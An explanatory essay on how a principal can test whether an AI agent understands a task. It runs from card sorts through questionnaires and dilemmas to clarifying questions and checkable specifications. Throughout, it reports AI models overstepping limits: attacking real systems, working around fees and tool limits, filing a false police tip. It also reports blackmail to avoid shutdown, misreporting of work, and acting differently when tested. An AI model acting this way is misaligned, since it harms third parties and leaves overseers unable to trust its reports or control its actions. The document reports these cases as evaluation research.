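The manager wouldn't need ratings or card sorts if the agent's goals were written down for anyone to read. Some robots and software agents come close to this, because their programmers represent goals, plans, roles and permissions as logical statements that the program uses to choose its actions. For a rescue team, the statements might record which robot is searching which area, who can give it orders and what equipment it needs. The program also has rules for updating these statements. For example, when one member proposes a goal and another accepts it,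 both record that the second member now has that goal.

Several robots can share one store of such statements, so their models agree by design. People can't connect to the store, so the robots have to tell them about changes and track what those people know.

For the database, a programmer might write that deletion is allowed only if the manager has approved the list, and that the agent must make a backup. The manager could read these rules in a minute and would notice if the one about approval were missing. Unlike a relatedness rating, such a rule also shows the direction of the relation.

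However, the manager would also need to know what makes the program record the list as approved. If it does so after sending the list and receiving no objection for an hour, the rule about deletion looks correct but doesn't protect the records. The misunderstanding is now in the definition of "approved" instead of the rule, so the manager has to inspect both.

An agent built on a language model usually has no such store of rules that fully determines its behaviour. It may keep a written plan or task list that the manager can read, but the model produced that text and can depart from it. It therefore matters whether an AI's description of a task predicts what it will do.

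### Language models that sort cards

A researcher can run the exercise with a language model. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2025) did this in *Card Sorting Simulator* for website designers, who use card sorts to find out where people would look for things in a menu. They knew of only one earlier attempt, from 2024. In that study, ChatGPT sorted 40 products, and its placements matched those of 200 people 68% of the time on average.

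Kuric and colleagues collected 28 open card sorts that designers had run for their own projects, with 1,399 participants in total. A typical study had 34 cards and 34 participants. To get one human result for each study, the researchers counted how often people had put each pair of cards together and used these counts to group the cards into piles. They then gave the same cards to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked it to produce one of three things:

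- a separate sort for each participant
- a table of how often participants would put each pair together
- a single sort that best represented the whole group.

The human results had a median of 8 piles. The other figures in the table are averages over the 28 studies.

| What GPT-4o produced | Median number of piles | Normalised mutual information | Adjusted Rand index | Cards to move for a perfect match |
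| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate sorts | 10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 19 |
| Table of pairs | 8.5 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 12 |
| Single sort | 8 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 11 |

Kuric and colleagues' main measure was normalised mutual information, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much knowing a card's pile in one sort tells you about its pile in the other. Like the plain Rand index, it doesn't correct for chance. If you deal 32 cards at random into eight piles of four, twice, the two sorts will score about 0.43 on average. The 0.68 is therefore less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement, and the 0.50 for separate sorts is only a little above chance.

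The adjusted Rand index does correct for chance, and its value of 0.42 for the single sort indicates a similar level of agreement. The database agent's piles scored 0.375 against the manager's, and those two disagreed about where approval belongs. GPT-4o had clearly learned something about how people organise these topics, but the agreement was too low for a principal to rely on.

Kuric and colleagues also asked three other models to sort the cards once. The adjusted Rand index was 0.48 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.46 for Gemini 2.0 Pro and 0.41 for DeepSeek V3, so the choice of model made little difference. Agreement was lower when the card labels required specialist knowledge than when they were simple. This is a drawback for a test before deployment, because a principal has more reason to worry about a specialised task than about one that everybody understands.

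The models' piles were often too general. In a study about finance, the model put a large share of the cards under "Financial operations", while people sorted operations into several smaller piles. A model might similarly put approval and the backup in one pile called "safeguards". That is a sensible category, but the manager puts approval with deletion because approval has to come first.

The models also made clerical errors. Most often they left out cards, and sometimes a model stated that it had included every card when it hadn't. The researchers had to rerun about 17% of the prompts. All four models date from February 2025 or earlier, so these errors are weak evidence about the agents that people use at the end of 2026, and the agreement scores may also be out of date. UXtweak, a company that sells card-sorting software, provided the data and some of the funding, and two of the three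 authors work with its research arm. The researchers nevertheless advise designers to use the simulated sorts only as early feedback, not as a replacement for human participants.

### The typical person and the particular principal

Kuric and colleagues compared each model with the combined sort of a whole group, which may not match any individual's sort. Even a perfect score would therefore not have shown that a model understood any one participant. Suppose three managers sort the five database cards: delete (D), approval (A), backup (B), order histories (O) and Friday (F).

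| Manager | Piles |
| --- | --- |
| Ana | {D, A}, {B}, {O}, {F} |
| Ben | {D}, {A}, {B, O}, {F} |
| Carla | {D, A}, {B, O, F} |

Two of the three managers put deletion with approval, and two put the backup with the order histories. No other pair has a majority. Combining the sorts by majority gives {D, A}, {B, O}, {F}, which none of the managers made. An AI that produced this sort would match the group's combined sort exactly but would not match any individual manager's. Kuric and colleagues used a more elaborate method to combine their sorts, but it can have the same effect.

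Knowing what people typically think is still useful to an agent. Principals leave a lot out of their instructions because they assume, usually correctly, that everybody would understand them the same way. If most managers who ask for approval before a deletion want to see the list first, an agent that knows this will usually do the right thing without asking. It will fail a manager who wants something unusual, and a study of typical answers can't detect that failure because the usual answer is scored as correct.

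The distinction also affects how a manager should read an agent's score. Suppose the agent agrees with the manager on 18 of 20 questions, and on 17 of those 18 the manager's answer is the one most managers would give. The agent could have got those 17 right without learning anything about this manager. The informative questions are the ones on which the manager differs from most managers. If the agent gave the usual answer to both questions it missed, there are three of these, and it got only one right.

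Some evidence suggests that the models in the card-sorting study gave typical answers regardless of whom they were supposed to represent. Kuric and colleagues ran the single-sort prompt with and without background information about the study, such as the participants' age and gender or the designer's instructions to them. With GPT-4o, the adjusted Rand index was 0.42 either way. The background information made no significant difference even in the eight studies that specified what kind of people should take part.

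An agent might still use what it knows about its principal. Most of the designers' instructions explained how to move the cards, not how to think about them, and 20 of the 28 studies didn't explicitly describe who could take part. A manager's instructions, emails and past decisions contain far more about what the manager wants.

GPT-4o did worse at imitating individuals. When it had to produce a separate sort for each participant, the results were mostly noise, and in 5 of the 28 studies it gave every participant the same sort. But it had to invent dozens of people at once from almost no information. The study didn't test the easier case of an agent that works for one manager.

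The prompts had the model imagine that it represented the participants, so its card sorts were predictions of what other people would do. A researcher who wants to know how an agent itself would approach the work has to ask a different question. The database agent might correctly predict that the manager would put approval before deletion, yet put deletion first in its own plan.

The manager should therefore ask for both, in separate sessions so that one answer doesn't influence the other. If the agent gets both wrong, it has misunderstood what the manager wants, and a clearer instruction may be enough. If it predicts the manager's order correctly but still plans to delete first, explaining the order again is unlikely to help, because the agent already knows it.

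## Does an AI's description of a task predict what it will do?

Suppose the database agent puts the manager's cards in the right order, with approval before deletion. To conclude that the agent will wait for approval, the manager has to assume two things. The first is that the answer is stable, so that the agent would give it again if the test were repeated tomorrow, reworded, or run with the project files open. The second is that whatever produced the answer will also determine what the agent does once it can delete records, even if it meets an obstacle.

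Either assumption can fail on its own. One agent might answer "approval first" every time and still delete first. Another might always wait for approval but sort the cards differently from one session to the next because the labels are ambiguous. Team researchers could test both assumptions together by checking whether people's scores predicted their performance. With an AI, it's worth testing them separately, because checking whether its answers are consistent takes only more questions, while checking whether they match its actions requires watching it act.

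### Would the agent answer the same way again?

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently in two sessions. One correct card order is therefore weak evidence. If the agent gets the order right in all of 20 separate sessions, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If it gets the order right in all of 100 sessions, that limit falls to 3%.

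A model's actions can vary in the same way. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model stopped its attack when it realised that the systems were real. The researchers then re-ran it from points in the record of that run, and in most of the re-runs it carried on attacking. The original run alone would have made the model seem more restrained than it was.

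Small changes in wording can also change an AI's answers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained experimental models on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to behave and why. They then asked open-ended questions about values in two forms, "what do you think" and "what does Claude think". The answers differed, even for Claude Opus 4.5, a released model. The manager might likewise get different answers to "When will you ask for approval?" and "When should the agent ask for approval?"

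Role instructions can have a larger effect. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, gave two small language models a questionnaire about 17 values, with questions such as "Should I continue until everything is perfect?" They repeated it after giving the models invented roles, each with a name, gender, job and personality type. On average, a role changed the scores for 14.6 of the 17 values in Gemma-2B-IT and for 7.7 in Llama3-8B-IT.

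These figures probably overstate the problem for current agents. Both models are tiny and old by late-2026 standards, and the researchers counted any difference in score as a change, however small. The researchers also told the model to answer according to its values and then gave it a person's traits, so part of the shift may be role-play.

Kang and colleagues' results on side effects are more troubling for the manager. They used the answers to estimate which values depend on which others. When a role changed one value in Gemma, the values estimated to depend on it changed 69% of the time, but the others also changed 56% of the time. For Llama, the figures were 57% and 47%. So even with the estimated dependencies, it was hard to predict which other values a new role would change. If the manager adds "work quickly" to the agent's instructions, the agent may change how it treats approval as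 well as the deadline.

Other changes make little difference. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, had models answer survey questions from the COVID-19 pandemic as if they were particular people, and varied the date and background news in the prompt. Accuracy hardly changed for three of the four models. DeepSeek V4-Flash, for example, stayed between 76.5% and 77.0%. This is reassuring, although individual answers could still have changed if gains on some questions offset losses on others.

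The order of the questions may also matter, as it did when people rated, mapped and sorted driving terms in a study by Evans and colleagues. The manager can check this by shuffling the cards and rewording the questions between sessions. This takes the manager little effort, because the agent does the extra work and the manager's own answers remain the standard.

### A result belongs to the model and its context

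The agent that answers the manager's questions consists of a language model, its instructions, the documents it has read, its tools and the session so far. If any of these changes, it is a different agent, and the old result may not apply.

Zhang and Ma found that the information in the prompt accounted for most of the differences in how well models predicted people's answers to a personality questionnaire. Relevant details about the person helped a good deal, much more than demographic details such as age and gender. They also warn that one detail can lead a model to assume others. If a prompt describes somebody as 65, the model may also make assumptions about retirement, health and income. Similarly, an instruction that calls the database agent "a senior data engineer" could lead it to make assumptions about how much senior engineers may decide alone, even though the manager wrote nothing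 about that.

An agent's name can affect what it does. Kutasov and colleagues found that, in a fictional scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They think safety training had taught the model to behave well as the character called Claude, and that under another name it relied on what it had learned from general text, including stories about dangerous AIs.

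Having tools can also affect how a model behaves. In earlier tests by Anthropic, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues trace the Claude 4 models' failures largely to the fact that nearly all of the training meant to make them behave well consisted of conversations without tools. That training had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but its effects didn't carry over to settings where the model could act. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to the training conversations, behaviour in the fictional dilemmas improved faster, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

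A questionnaire is also a conversation, so it could produce the same false reassurance. The manager should at least give the questionnaire to the agent with its real instructions and tools, rather than to the bare model in a chat window.

That still leaves out the context that builds up during the work. The runs in Anthropic's security incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. In the most serious one, the model Claude Mythos 5 kept taking signs of the real internet as part of a simulation. The researchers later showed fresh copies of the model the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the preceding work, and the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. A card sort before the clean-up also tests a fresh copy, but by its twentieth hour the agent may read an ambiguous email from the manager as approval when it wouldn't have at the start.

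### When words and actions disagree

Somebody's stated priorities can conflict with their revealed priorities, which are the ones their choices imply. Anthropic describes a clear example in its September assessment. Claude Fable 5 had called price-fixing unethical, but in a business evaluation it fixed prices and gave reasons why this was acceptable. This shows that a model can give the right answer about a rule and then break it, but one case can't show how common such conflicts are.

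The security incidents provide better evidence, because the researchers changed what the models knew and checked whether their actions changed. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. Throughout its written reasoning, the model said that the environment was simulated. The researchers edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real, then re-ran the model from points in the record. Mythos 5 then acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions didn't change much. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

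Anthropic initially reported that its models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It now writes that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched the fictional target's. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

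Opus 4.7 misunderstood what it was allowed to do, much as the database agent misunderstood approval, and it acted differently once it had better information. A questionnaire could find such a mistake, and a clearer instruction could largely correct it. Neither would have helped much with Mythos 5, because its statements about the situation had little influence on what it did.

The manager can run a small version of this experiment. If the agent answers wrongly, the manager explains that approval means approving the list before the deletion, then checks the agent's next answer and its behaviour on a copy of the database. If only the answer changes, the questionnaire measures something that doesn't control the deletion.

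Some evidence also links models' answers to their actions. Among Kutasov and colleagues' experimental models, those that recalled the constitution more accurately gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and did better on the blackmail test. The constitution doesn't mention the blackmail scenario, so the models can't have been repeating a memorised solution.

However, those models differed mainly in the amount and kinds of text about the constitution they were trained on, and more text could have improved recall and conduct separately. The correlation is also across many models, whereas the manager has one agent and wants to know whether its description predicts its conduct. In a later stage of training, recall improved but answers to open-ended questions about values did not, so a model can get better at recalling the rules without getting better at applying them.

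Dilemmas are a natural way to compare an agent's stated and revealed priorities, because they force it to choose between two goals. In the earlier example, the manager and the agent gave the same low rating to the deadline and the order histories, although they would sacrifice different ones. Suppose the manager now asks the agent which matters more, and it ranks the histories above the deadline. The manager then tests it on a copy of the database, in a simulation where it is Friday afternoon and half of the histories are still unchecked. If the agent skips the unchecked histories in 14 of 20 trials, it usually puts the deadline first, contrary to its stated ranking.

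Having an agent only discuss a dilemma is still a way of giving it a questionnaire. An agent asked "What would you do if half the histories were unchecked?" has to predict its own behavior, and its prediction may be as wrong as a person's. The blackmail test is more informative because the model can actually send the email.

Even a trial run leaves some doubt about why the agent chose as it did. It may have skipped the histories because it values the deadline more, or because it took a customer name in the records as proof that no check was needed. The manager would correct the first with an instruction about priorities and the second with a fact about the data. The agent's explanation can suggest which reason applies, but it is more reliable to change the fact and rerun the trial, as the researchers did with Opus 4.7.

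### When the agent can tell it is a test

An agent will probably recognise that a set of twenty cards is not ordinary work. If it behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, its answers on the cards will look better than its conduct at work. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran one fictional scenario 20 times per model. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 runs that the scenario might be an evaluation, while models from companies other than Google did so in at most two. Counts like these miss any model that recognises a test without writing that it has.

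Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change the result, but there is some evidence that an AI's answers depend on who it expects to read them. When Anthropic's researchers asked Mythos 5 about its actions afterwards, it was more willing to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer. The manager's test also has an audience, since the person who will decide whether to deploy the agent reads every answer.

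Tests can also be hard to interpret when the model behaves badly. In Anthropic's simulated version of the security exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They may have been reckless, or they may have rightly judged that nobody could get hurt, and the researchers are cautious about applying the result to the real world.

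Anthropic's pre-release tests of its models had not revealed behaviour this serious. None of them had combined an exercise that had no permitted solution with mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. The agents' conduct depended on that combination, and a questionnaire written by the same testers would probably have left it out too.

The soldiers in Lim and Klein's study also knew they were filling in a researcher's questionnaire, and their ratings still predicted performance three weeks later. It helped that they rated 91 pairs of statements for each model, which made it hard to guess the numbers the captains would give. An indirect method such as a card sort or a set of ratings is harder to game than a question like "Will you wait for approval?", which has an obvious best answer. But an agent that can predict the manager's card order can still reproduce it.

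### Training to the test

A score can also improve because someone trained the model on the test. To demonstrate this, Kutasov and colleagues measured misbehaviour in three fictional dilemmas, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time on average. The researchers wrote thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses that avoided the harmful option.

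| Training | Harmful choices in the test dilemmas |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that avoid the harmful option | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that also reason about ethics | about 3% |

The last kind of training removed most of the problem on the test. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this sort of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common. Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on such dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those in its training.

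A different kind of training worked better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. The model never has to act in these conversations, so they are quite unlike the test. Yet training on them improved test results as much as training on 28 times as much test-like material, and the model trained on them also did best on audits for overall misbehaviour.

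This second result suggests that understanding and conduct are connected, since practice at explaining what somebody should do changed what the model itself did. It also makes scores harder to interpret. A model trained on test cases and a model trained on reasons can score the same on the original dilemmas, so evaluators need to test them in new situations to tell them apart.

The same thing can happen on a small scale when a manager coaches an agent. If the agent puts approval after deletion, the manager will probably add a line such as "approval comes before deletion" to the instructions and repeat the card sort. A correct order the second time shows only that the agent has read the line. To find out whether it understands the reason, the manager has to ask about a case the line doesn't settle. For instance, the manager approves a list of 200 records on Wednesday, and the agent finds 30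 more duplicates on Thursday. An agent that understands why the manager wants to see the list will ask again before deleting the extra 30.

### Agents that work around restrictions

The conflicts so far come mainly from tests that somebody designed to provoke them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report published in October, covers more ordinary work, in which Claude models took actions on real websites that nobody had intended. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. The company puts the cases into four categories:

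- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form when the model should not have
- getting around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages.

Most of these are forms of what Anthropic calls "persistence", meaning cases where Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. We can't tell how common the behaviour is, because the report doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred (Rijo, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, 2026).

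Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the best-known case. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. One page, on a Philadelphia police website, described an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, and submitted the form.

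A closed card sort might have prevented this if one of the cards had read "submit a form on a real website". The people who wrote the instructions would have had to decide which pile that card belonged in, and could have seen where the model put it. But they had already listed the actions they were worried about, and submitting forms wasn't on the list. People who forget to mention an action in the instructions are quite likely to leave it off the cards too.

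A general question would probably not have revealed the problem either, because a model would very likely answer no if asked whether it may send false information to the police. Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content for the task and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. If so, the model may have had the right rule and failed to connect it with the page. If it had written down its plan for that page before acting, a reader would have seen the tip immediately, but nobody could have asked for that plan in advance because the page was chosen at random.

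The workarounds raise a different difficulty, which is that we may not know what the model would have said beforehand. In one case Bot Mutiny describes, Claude Mythos 5 was helping a researcher with a statistics project. On a state agency's public dashboard, it found an access token that let it search the agency's database without paying the fee. A questionnaire could have asked what the model would do if the data cost money, but nobody asked, so we don't know whether it would have answered "look for another way in" or "ask you first". The first answer would have warned the researcher, and the second would have reassured them, perhaps wrongly.

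The answer might have been sincere, meaning that in a fresh session the model would have planned to ask whenever it met a fee. The temptation came from an opening that appeared midway through the work. In the database example, the manager might not reply on Thursday, and the agent might discover that it has permission to edit the "approved" field in the customer system. Even if it had ordered the cards correctly, with approval before deletion, it could follow that order by filling in the field itself.

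The cards didn't cover this because they describe only how the task goes when everything works. The manager can improve the test by adding obstacles, such as a missing reply, a failed backup or a locked table, and asking what the agent would do about each. "Stop and ask" should be one of the cards. The obstacles won't cover every opening the agent may come across, but they do cover the moment when its plan is blocked, which is when persistence begins.

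### What a wrong answer is worth

An AI's answers can still be useful despite these problems. People also misreport what they know and what they will do, yet structured measures of their mental models modestly predict team performance. Researchers used the soldiers' ratings without requiring them to be a perfect record of the soldiers' thinking.

These results from humans may not hold for language models. Developers train models to give answers that people approve of, whereas nobody had trained the soldiers to match their captains' ratings. We therefore expect a model to give correct answers more readily than a soldier, and those answers to be weaker evidence of later behavior.

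A wrong answer, though, is useful to the manager even if it doesn't control the agent's behaviour. If the agent puts approval after deletion, either it would delete too early, or its answers don't match its actions and the manager can't rely on them. In both cases, the manager has reason not to give the agent the task yet.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 agents would delete records without approval, and that the card sort catches 12 of them. Of the 80 agents that would wait for approval, 4 get the order wrong by accident.

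| | Approval in the right place | Approval in the wrong place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would wait for approval | 76 | 4 |
| Would delete without approval | 8 | 12 |

Before the test, an agent has a 20% chance of being dangerous. That chance rises to 75% (12 in 16) if the agent puts approval in the wrong place, but falls only to about 10% (8 in 84) if it puts approval in the right place. A manager who would refuse to deploy an agent with a 20% risk of deleting records unasked would probably also refuse at 10%.

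Now suppose developers have trained their agents on card sorts like this one, so that the test catches only 2 of the 20 dangerous agents. An agent that gets the order right then has an 18 in 94 chance of being dangerous, or 19%, about the same as before the test. A wrong order is also weaker evidence of danger than it was, because 4 of the 6 agents that fail would have waited. Failure is strong evidence only if dangerous agents fail much more often than safe ones.

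The manager should therefore investigate a failure before rejecting the agent. Repeating the test in fresh sessions can expose a random slip but not a badly written card, because a safe agent may misread the same label every time. To check the card, the manager has to reword it or ask the agent what it took "approval" to mean. If the agent says it took the word to mean sign-off on the finished work, the manager has found the misunderstanding before losing any records.

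## How else can a misunderstanding be found before or during the work?

The manager may not need cards or ratings to discover that the agent misunderstands "approval". The agent might ask what the word means, the manager might see the mistake in a written plan, or a colleague might notice it in the agent's first few actions. A card sort is worth the manager's time only if it finds misunderstandings that these simpler checks miss.

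### How often do agents misunderstand their users?

Good evidence comes from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on 1,639 software projects. The study counted a breakdown as a misalignment when the developer made it visible by correcting the agent or objecting to what it did. A language model searched the logs for such episodes, and a second pass removed nearly half of its findings because the conversation didn't support them, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and accepted 93% as genuine.

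| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
| --- | --- |
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or system | 11.6% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can belong to several categories. A test of shared understanding mainly targets agents that misread the request or go beyond it. Allowing for overlap, these two problems occur in about a third of the episodes. In 44% of the misreadings, the developer had left an important gap in the instruction. One developer asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages, and got endless scrolling instead.

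The most common problem is harder for such a test to find. Tang and colleagues attribute 74% of the broken constraints to agents that failed to follow an instruction they had clearly received, and such an agent could place every card correctly and still break the rule.

In about 90% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of those the agent had crossed an explicit limit on its authority, for example by finalising a release without confirmation. Deleting customer records without approval would belong in this group. The count is rough, because the model that labelled severity matched the experts only 64% of the time.

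The study misses errors that developers never mentioned. Some developers silently fixed the code, and others presumably never noticed the problem. The developers were also following the work closely enough to object. The manager leaves after giving the instruction, so the agent could misunderstand approval for days without an objection that this study would count.

Misalignments per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. But broken constraints and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of them, so the manager can rely less on the agent's account of its work.

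### Questions from the agent

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI research agents, distinguishes three responses to a vague request. The agent can ask a question, state an assumption and go ahead, or show no sign of noticing that anything is unclear. If the database agent writes "I'm assuming you'll sign off once I've finished", the manager can correct that assumption, but must read the message before the agent deletes anything.

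How often an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it judges when to ask. An agent that questioned every instruction would catch all the vague ones, but its needless questions about the clear ones would be tiresome. *CLEAT* (2026) presents a way of training agents to ask better questions. The trained agent asked questions about 85.6% of the vague instructions in a test set. Across vague and clear instructions, it judged correctly whether to ask 84% of the time. Other methods with similar asking rates differed considerably in judgement.

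*Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, points out that unnecessary questions also waste the user's effort and can fill the agent's context with irrelevant information. Users also can't always answer. *LHAW* (2026) suggests that an agent should ask only when the benefit of the answer outweighs the disruption to the user, and finds that current agents have no robust way to judge this.

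Suppose restoring wrongly deleted records would take 40 hours, and answering a question takes the manager five minutes. If the agent sees a 5% chance that it has misunderstood approval, asking saves two hours on average, so it is worth the manager's time. If the agent sees a chance of one in a thousand, asking saves only 2.4 minutes on average, less than the manager would spend answering, so the agent goes ahead. The calculation is correct in both cases, but an agent that is confidently wrong will never ask. This is the main weakness of relying on questions. A card sort avoids it because the agent has to answer whether or not it feels unsure.

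In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when part of an instruction is unclear. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version was complete, and the other six left the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. They ran every version three times with 20 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that manages the model's context and tools.

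When the goal was unclear, the agents' task completion rate fell by 57 percentage points. When the constraints were unclear, it fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points. Most of those runs would have looked successful to someone who checked only whether the task was completed.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. Whenever an agent asked a question, they replaced its result with the same agent's average result on the complete version of the task. By this estimate, answers would have recovered much of the unfinished work but left most of the constraint violations. Agents get stuck and ask when they don't know what to produce, but they can usually finish without asking if all they're missing is a restriction.

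The fall of 73 points is partly due to a strict standard, because in half of the unclear versions the agent broke a restriction nobody had told it about. But a manager who forgets to mention a rule puts the agent in the same position. The estimate also assumes that users answer fully, so real answers would probably help less.

Questions can also reveal that the people giving the instructions disagree. Lindley and colleagues observed a scientific team that had an agent ask structured questions one at a time before it started an analysis. On one occasion, three team members gave three different answers to the same question. If the principal is an organisation, somebody has to settle such differences before anyone can score the agent's answers.

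### Restating the task and reviewing a plan

People in conversation constantly check that they have understood each other, which researchers call grounding. One person presents something and the other shows that they have understood it, for example by acknowledging it, repeating it back or moving on to a relevant next step (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026, *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*).

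An agent can do the same by restating the task. But if it writes "I'll remove the duplicates and get your approval", it repeats the ambiguous word, and the manager will readily agree. A restatement is more useful if it describes what will happen: "On Thursday night I'll delete 412 records, and on Friday I'll send you the result to sign off." The manager would probably object at once.

A written plan is a longer restatement. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used AI agents for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight and paying a credit card bill. The agent first wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers compared different levels of user involvement in each stage.

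People who could change the plan or the individual steps often repaired mistakes, and the results improved. But taking part didn't help them judge how far to trust the result. He and colleagues think this may be because a wrong plan can look plausible. Taking part was also mentally demanding and made people less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks their changes made the plan worse. Agents have improved a great deal since early 2025 and probably write better plans, but an agent can still write a good plan based on a misunderstanding of what the user wants.

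A plan that lists "delete records" before "request approval" would show the manager the problem immediately. But the plan might say "process the duplicates, with manager approval", which the manager would read one way and the agent would carry out another. In a card sort, the manager arranges the cards before seeing the agent's version, so the comparison shows any difference without relying on the manager to notice it. That is probably the best reason to use a card sort as well as a plan.

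If nobody catches the misunderstanding at this stage, it can lead to what Wang and colleagues call a "clarification spiral". The agent starts work on a wrong assumption, the user rejects the result and adds requests, and the agent misunderstands those too. This is annoying when the agent writes code that the user can throw away, but the manager may not get a second attempt at the customer records.

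### Turning an intention into a specification

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) proposes translating what a user wants into specifications that a computer can check. In its example, which is very close to the manager's task, a user asks a program to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The program could keep one copy of each number, giving 1, 2, 3, 4, or it could remove every number that appears more than once, giving 1, 3, 4. In the database, the second reading would erase every customer who had been entered twice.

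The simplest specification is a test, which gives an example input and the correct output. A more general kind is a condition that the program checks every time it runs. Some specifications allow a mathematical proof that the program is correct for every possible input. The most complete specifications are written in specialised languages, and a computer can generate the program from them.

The TiCoder system uses tests to find out what the user means. It generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they give different outputs, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. Each answer rules out some candidates. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share who correctly judged whether AI-written code was right rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short benchmark problems.

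TiCoder's questions can be easier to answer than "What do you mean by duplicates?", because the user only has to recognise the right result. The manager could similarly look at three example records and say which should disappear. However, TiCoder looks for ambiguity where the candidates differ. If every candidate implements approval as sign-off afterwards, they all behave the same way, and the user never gets a question about it.

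To enforce approval, the manager might specify that the agent may delete only records on a list the manager approved earlier. Software can check this rule at every deletion and stop the agent during the work, whereas a card sort only records what the agent answered beforehand.

Lahiri judges a specification by whether it accepts all correct behaviour, which he calls soundness, and rejects incorrect behaviour, which he calls completeness. The manager's rule is incomplete because an agent that deletes nothing or skips the backup still satisfies it. Experts make similar mistakes. Reviewers gave the label "strong" to an AI-written specification for finding the elements two lists share, although a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it.

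Only the user can say whether a specification is right. If the agent writes both the program and the tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both. Wang and colleagues argue that such tests are not independent evidence, because the user must then also check whether the tests capture the intention. The manager should therefore write the rule about approval, or at least read it carefully.

### Can a few questions certify agreement?

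In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for a short set of questions, like a driving test, that shows whether an AI system shares a person's values. They define values by a reward function, which gives each situation a score. A system is exactly aligned with a person if whatever it considers best is also best by the person's scores.

Suppose the manager cares about only two things, unchecked order histories and delay:

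score = −a × (hundreds of unchecked histories) − b × (days late)

For the manager, a is 3 and b is 1, so checking another hundred histories is worth a delay of up to three days. The agent uses the same formula with unknown weights. The manager asks it two questions:

- Would you finish two days late to check another hundred histories?
- Would you finish four days late to do so?

The manager would answer yes and then no. If the agent gives the same answers, its *a* must be more than two but less than four times its *b*. It must then agree with the manager on all trades of two days or less per hundred histories, and on all trades of four days or more. If no other trades can come up in this job, the two questions cover every case, even though the number of possible cases is unlimited.

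The general method works the same way with more features. Each of the person's preferences between two courses of action rules out some of the weights the system could have, and the tester drops any question whose answer follows from the others. In a simulated driving task with a simulated person's preferences, the best tests identified aligned systems with 100% accuracy, and one of these tests needed only six questions, selected from 100 preferences. In a pilot with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%.

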